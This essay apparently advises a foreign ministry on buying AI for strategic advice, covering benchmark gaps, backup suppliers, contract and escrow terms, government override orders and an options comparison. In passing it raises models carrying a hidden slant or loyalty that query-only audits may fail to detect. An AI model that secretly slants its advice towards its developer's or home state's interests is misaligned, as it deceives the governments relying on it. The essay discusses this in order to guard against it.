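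Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, predict how often one competitor will beat another. On the usual scale, a competitor with a lead of D points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons. Opus 5.5 would therefore beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in about 67 per cent of comparisons, Ergo in about 74 per cent and Mistral Large 4 in about 93 per cent.

Ergo finished 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on the private coding test, even though Amazon wrote the test from its own work, which may favour Ergo. The gap is much larger on very long tasks, where Ergo led the open models with 20.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. It almost disappears on GDPval-AA, another of the professional tests, where Mistral Large 4 scored 86.7, slightly more than Fable 5.2. Although none of these tests measures strategic judgement, a ministry would probably notice little difference in a two-page briefing,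 but a large one if it asked a model to work through years of treaty records on its own.

The French model has the weakest scores of the five, but its origin is the easiest for a European ministry to accept. Mistral trained it from scratch on European infrastructure, so unlike many national models, it isn't built on another developer's weights. It could still be slanted by the web pages in its training data.

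### What a second and a third supplier add

A second supplier helps much more if the ministry has already tested its model and connected it to the systems analysts use than if the ministry has only signed a contract. In a crisis, the ministry won't have time to check whether the replacement model interprets its cables correctly.

Suppose each American provider has a 4 per cent chance in any year of cutting off the ministry for its own reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a dispute over terms. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a US order that binds all of them. With n American providers, the chance of losing every one of them is

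0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04ⁿ,

if the providers' own reasons for leaving are unrelated. That comes to 5.9 per cent with one provider, 2.2 per cent with two and 2.0 per cent with three. The second provider removes most of the commercial risk, and the third adds almost nothing because the order is now nearly the whole danger. If the ministry instead adds an open-weight model on its own hardware, with a 1 per cent chance that the hardware is out of action when needed, the chance of having no model at all falls to about 0.02 per cent.

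The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a shared cause is more likely than several separate failures at once. The shared cause can also be a company. Amazon sells other companies' models alongside its own through its cloud, so a ministry that gets three developers' models through one Amazon account depends on Amazon for all three. Microsoft offers Mistral Large 4, a French model, on its own platform, and a ministry that used it there would still be relying on an American company.

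Using several suppliers also lets a ministry compare answers. Averaging numerical estimates removes only the errors that the models don't share, but comparison can also help when the answers aren't numerical. Suppose a ministry asks Kimi and Ergo whether to let a Chinese company buy a port. If Ergo rates the security risk as large and Kimi rates it as small, officials can ask each model which facts its answer depends on and check them. If both rate the risk as large, Kimi's answer deserves more weight than Ergo's, because the Chinese government presumably wants the sale.

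Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same articles, or if one developer trained its model on another's answers. When models disagree, officials can quote the recommendation they already favoured. The ministry can limit this risk by deciding in advance which models to ask and keeping all the answers on file.

Comparing hosted models also exposes a ministry's questions to more outsiders. Each provider that receives a question can learn from it, and using a provider in another country may give another government access to it. A ministry should therefore compare hosted models only on questions that it wouldn't mind the providers' governments reading, and use models on its own network for the rest.

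For secret work, the main obstacle to using several suppliers is getting their models approved. Suppose one team needs 60 days to test a new version of a model. Anthropic's last two Mythos releases were 84 days apart, a pace of about 4.3 versions a year. Three providers at that pace would release 13 versions a year, which would take 780 days to test, more than two teams could do in a year. One team can test about six, enough to keep the main model up to date with four tests and test each of two backups once. The backups would then be up to a year old, which is acceptable for models meant to keep urgent work going for a few weeks.

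A mid-sized state probably can't afford to have eight companies on its classified networks, as the Pentagon does. Such a state may do better with one backup that its analysts know well than with three they have never used.

### What a contract can promise

Standard terms give a government little protection. A ministry that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has to follow Anthropic's conditions, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. These conditions require users to comply with Anthropic's usage policy and its policy on supported countries and regions. If Anthropic stopped supporting a country, ministries there would lose the right to use the model.

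Notice periods are short as well. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in terms of service, quotes a clause in Amazon's cloud agreement that lets Amazon end it "for any reason" with at least 30 days' notice. A government can often negotiate better terms, and it should ask for at least as much notice as it would need to move to another model. It can find out how long that takes only by rehearsing the move.

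A ministry that has installed a copy of a model's weights can keep using it if the provider leaves, provided the copy runs without contacting the provider. Some software checks a licence or fetches a decryption key from a remote server each time it starts, so whoever controls the server can disable the software. The contract should rule this out and let the ministry go on using the copy after the agreement ends. If the provider won't hand over a copy, it might place one in escrow with an independent party, which would release it if the provider went bankrupt or stopped the service. Software buyers have long made such arrangements for source code. The escrow agent should keep the copy, and any keys it needs, outside the provider's home state.

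**Changes to the model.** The ministry needs notice before a new version arrives, and enough time with both versions to compare their answers to the same questions. The notice should also cover changes to the operating instructions and safety filters, because these can alter advice even when the version stays the same. If the ministry uses a hosted model, it can't easily verify that nothing has changed, but it can repeat a fixed set of questions every week and look for shifts larger than the model's normal variation.

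A foreign ministry buying AI for strategic advice can borrow contract terms from memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 on how federal agencies should buy AI. It tells agencies to guard against being locked in to one vendor by including terms on transferring data and models to another, and to require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it doesn't cover much of the strategic advice that the American government itself receives.

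Auditors who can only query a model often fail to find hidden behaviour, so an audit clause should give them access to the weights and training records. It should also let the ministry, or a body it trusts, choose the auditor, so that the provider can't satisfy the clause by commissioning a favourable report.

The leading American companies have recently promised audits of another kind. On 29 September 2026 they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

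Good audits could still help foreign customers, since a company with strong controls is less likely to let a rogue engineer tamper with a model. But each company hires its own auditor, and a foreign ministry has no right to see the findings unless its contract grants it. An auditor of internal controls also might not look for advice slanted towards the United States. The six companies do not include Amazon, Mistral or Moonshot.

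Governments already ask human advisers to disclose **conflicts of interest**. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, a contractor has a conflict if its other activities or relationships may leave it unable to give "impartial assistance or advice". A ministry could apply the same test to a model provider and ask it to disclose its large shareholders, its contracts with other governments, its most important foreign markets, the laws it is lobbying for or against, and any payment it receives for favouring a product. The ministry could then decide on which subjects to test the model for slant and which questions to take to another source.

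### Promises that an order would override

A contract with a provider does not bind the provider's home state. Anthropic's terms on Amazon's cloud require each party to comply with the laws that apply to it, and an American court would not make a company break an American order to honour a contract with a foreign ministry. Amazon's service terms from early 2022, preserved in Diffchecker's *AWS Terms and Conditions*, show how broad such an exception can be. They let Amazon remove a customer's content without prior notice in accordance with any "judicial, regulatory or other governmental order or request", provided it told the customer promptly afterwards unless the law forbade it. The current wording may differ, but a ministry that runs open weights on rented American servers should check it, because the server provider could shut the model down even though the model's developer cannot once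 the weights are downloaded.

| Promise | If the provider changes its mind | If the home state gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice before the service ends | The ministry can sue, and the provider will probably comply | The service can end the same day |
| The old version stays available beside the new one | The promise holds | The order can withdraw both |
| A working copy on the ministry's own network | The copy keeps running | The copy keeps running, but updates and support can stop |
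| A copy in escrow | The ministry receives it | The order can block its release if the holder or the keys are within the home state's reach |
| No storage of prompts | The promise holds, though the ministry can hardly check it | The provider may have to start collecting prompts, in secret |
| Audits of the weights and training records | The ministry can insist on them | The order can restrict what auditors see or report |
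| Disclosure of conflicts and government requests | Hiding a commercial tie is a breach of contract | The law can forbid the provider to mention the order |

An installed copy is the only protection that remains largely intact after an order, because it doesn't require the provider to do anything. Promises of future service are the weakest protection. No notice period would have helped against the order of 12 June, since Anthropic disabled Fable 5 the same evening.

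The ministry may not even get compensation, because contracts commonly excuse a company from doing what the law prohibits. It could instead ask the provider to deposit money with a bank outside the provider's home state, to be paid to the ministry if the service stops for any reason, including a government order. If switching to a prepared backup costs $8 million, the deposit should be about that much. The money can't replace advice during a crisis, but it would pay for the switch, and the risk of losing it would give the provider a reason to argue against the order.

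Contracts are therefore most useful against the provider's own decisions. They may be enough for a government worried about price rises, sudden changes to the model or the provider's bankruptcy.

### A foreign ministry compares its options

Suppose a US ally of ten million people trades heavily with both the United States and China. Its foreign ministry wants AI for 400 analysts and has four options. It could use a closed American model through hosted access, install one on an isolated network if a provider will sell it a copy, run a foreign open-weight model on its own hardware, or pay for a national model.

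| | Hosted access | Isolated foreign model | Foreign open weights | National model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | The provider can change the advice at any time, and the ministry can test only the answers | Fixed between versions, but the ministry may not be allowed to inspect the weights | Fixed, and open to inspection and retraining; a hidden loyalty may still escape detection | The state chooses the tuning, but any foreign base model brings its own slant |
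| Observation | The provider and host process every prompt, and American law can reach them | None over the network; support staff may still learn something | None, if the ministry runs the model itself | None abroad, if a trusted domestic operator runs it |
| Terms | The full usage policy, with monitoring | The usage policy, enforced by contract and trained refusals | The licence, and refusals that retraining can weaken | The state sets them, apart from the base model's licence |
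| Stoppage | Possible within hours | The copy keeps running, but updates can stop | The copy keeps running, but the developer may stop publishing new ones | No foreign company can stop the model, but new chips still come from abroad |
| Capability | The best on sale | The best version the provider will deliver, minus testing time | Roughly three to six months behind on general scores, and further on long or private tests, plus testing time | Usually the furthest behind, unless it starts from a strong open model |

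Testing delays an isolated closed model as much as an open one, so both fall further behind hosted models but the gap between them stays the same. If the ministry's team needs 60 days to test each version, an isolated closed model is at least 60 days behind the newest hosted one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 93 days behind, would be 153 days behind by the time analysts could use it, and Ergo would be 237 days behind. The isolated model would therefore be about three months ahead of the best open one, but the ministry would have to accept a usage policy and rely on one company for every update.

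The ministry can choose different options for different tasks. James Landay of Stanford HAI recommends that governments decide where in their AI systems to limit dependence and where it matters less. For the ministry, that means sorting its work by who would gain from reading its questions or slanting the answers.

Hosted access is good enough for summarising public reports, drafting speeches and answering consular questions. Preparation for trade talks with Washington should be done on the ministry's own network. Ergo is the most convenient open model for this, but it is American. Its developer can't know what the ministry will ask, though it could have given the model a general slant in advance. Kimi is stronger than Mistral Large 4, and its Chinese developer has no obvious reason to favour American exporters. But Beijing might welcome a quarrel between two allies, so advice from Kimi to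 walk out of the talks would need a second opinion. The ministry therefore asks Kimi and Mistral Large 4 the same questions, and its analysts examine the differences between the answers. For questions about Taiwan or the South China Sea, it uses Mistral Large 4 and Ergo instead.

It hires a small team to adapt Mistral Large 4 to the national language, test new versions and keep the servers running, rather than building a national model. It would buy an isolated American model only if the copy could run indefinitely without contacting the provider, and only if its own tests showed that three months' progress made a real difference to its work.

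Every three months the ministry switches off access to hosted models for a day without warning its analysts. The first time, a translation tool and the press office's media monitor stop working, because both had been sending requests to an American model without anyone in the ministry knowing.
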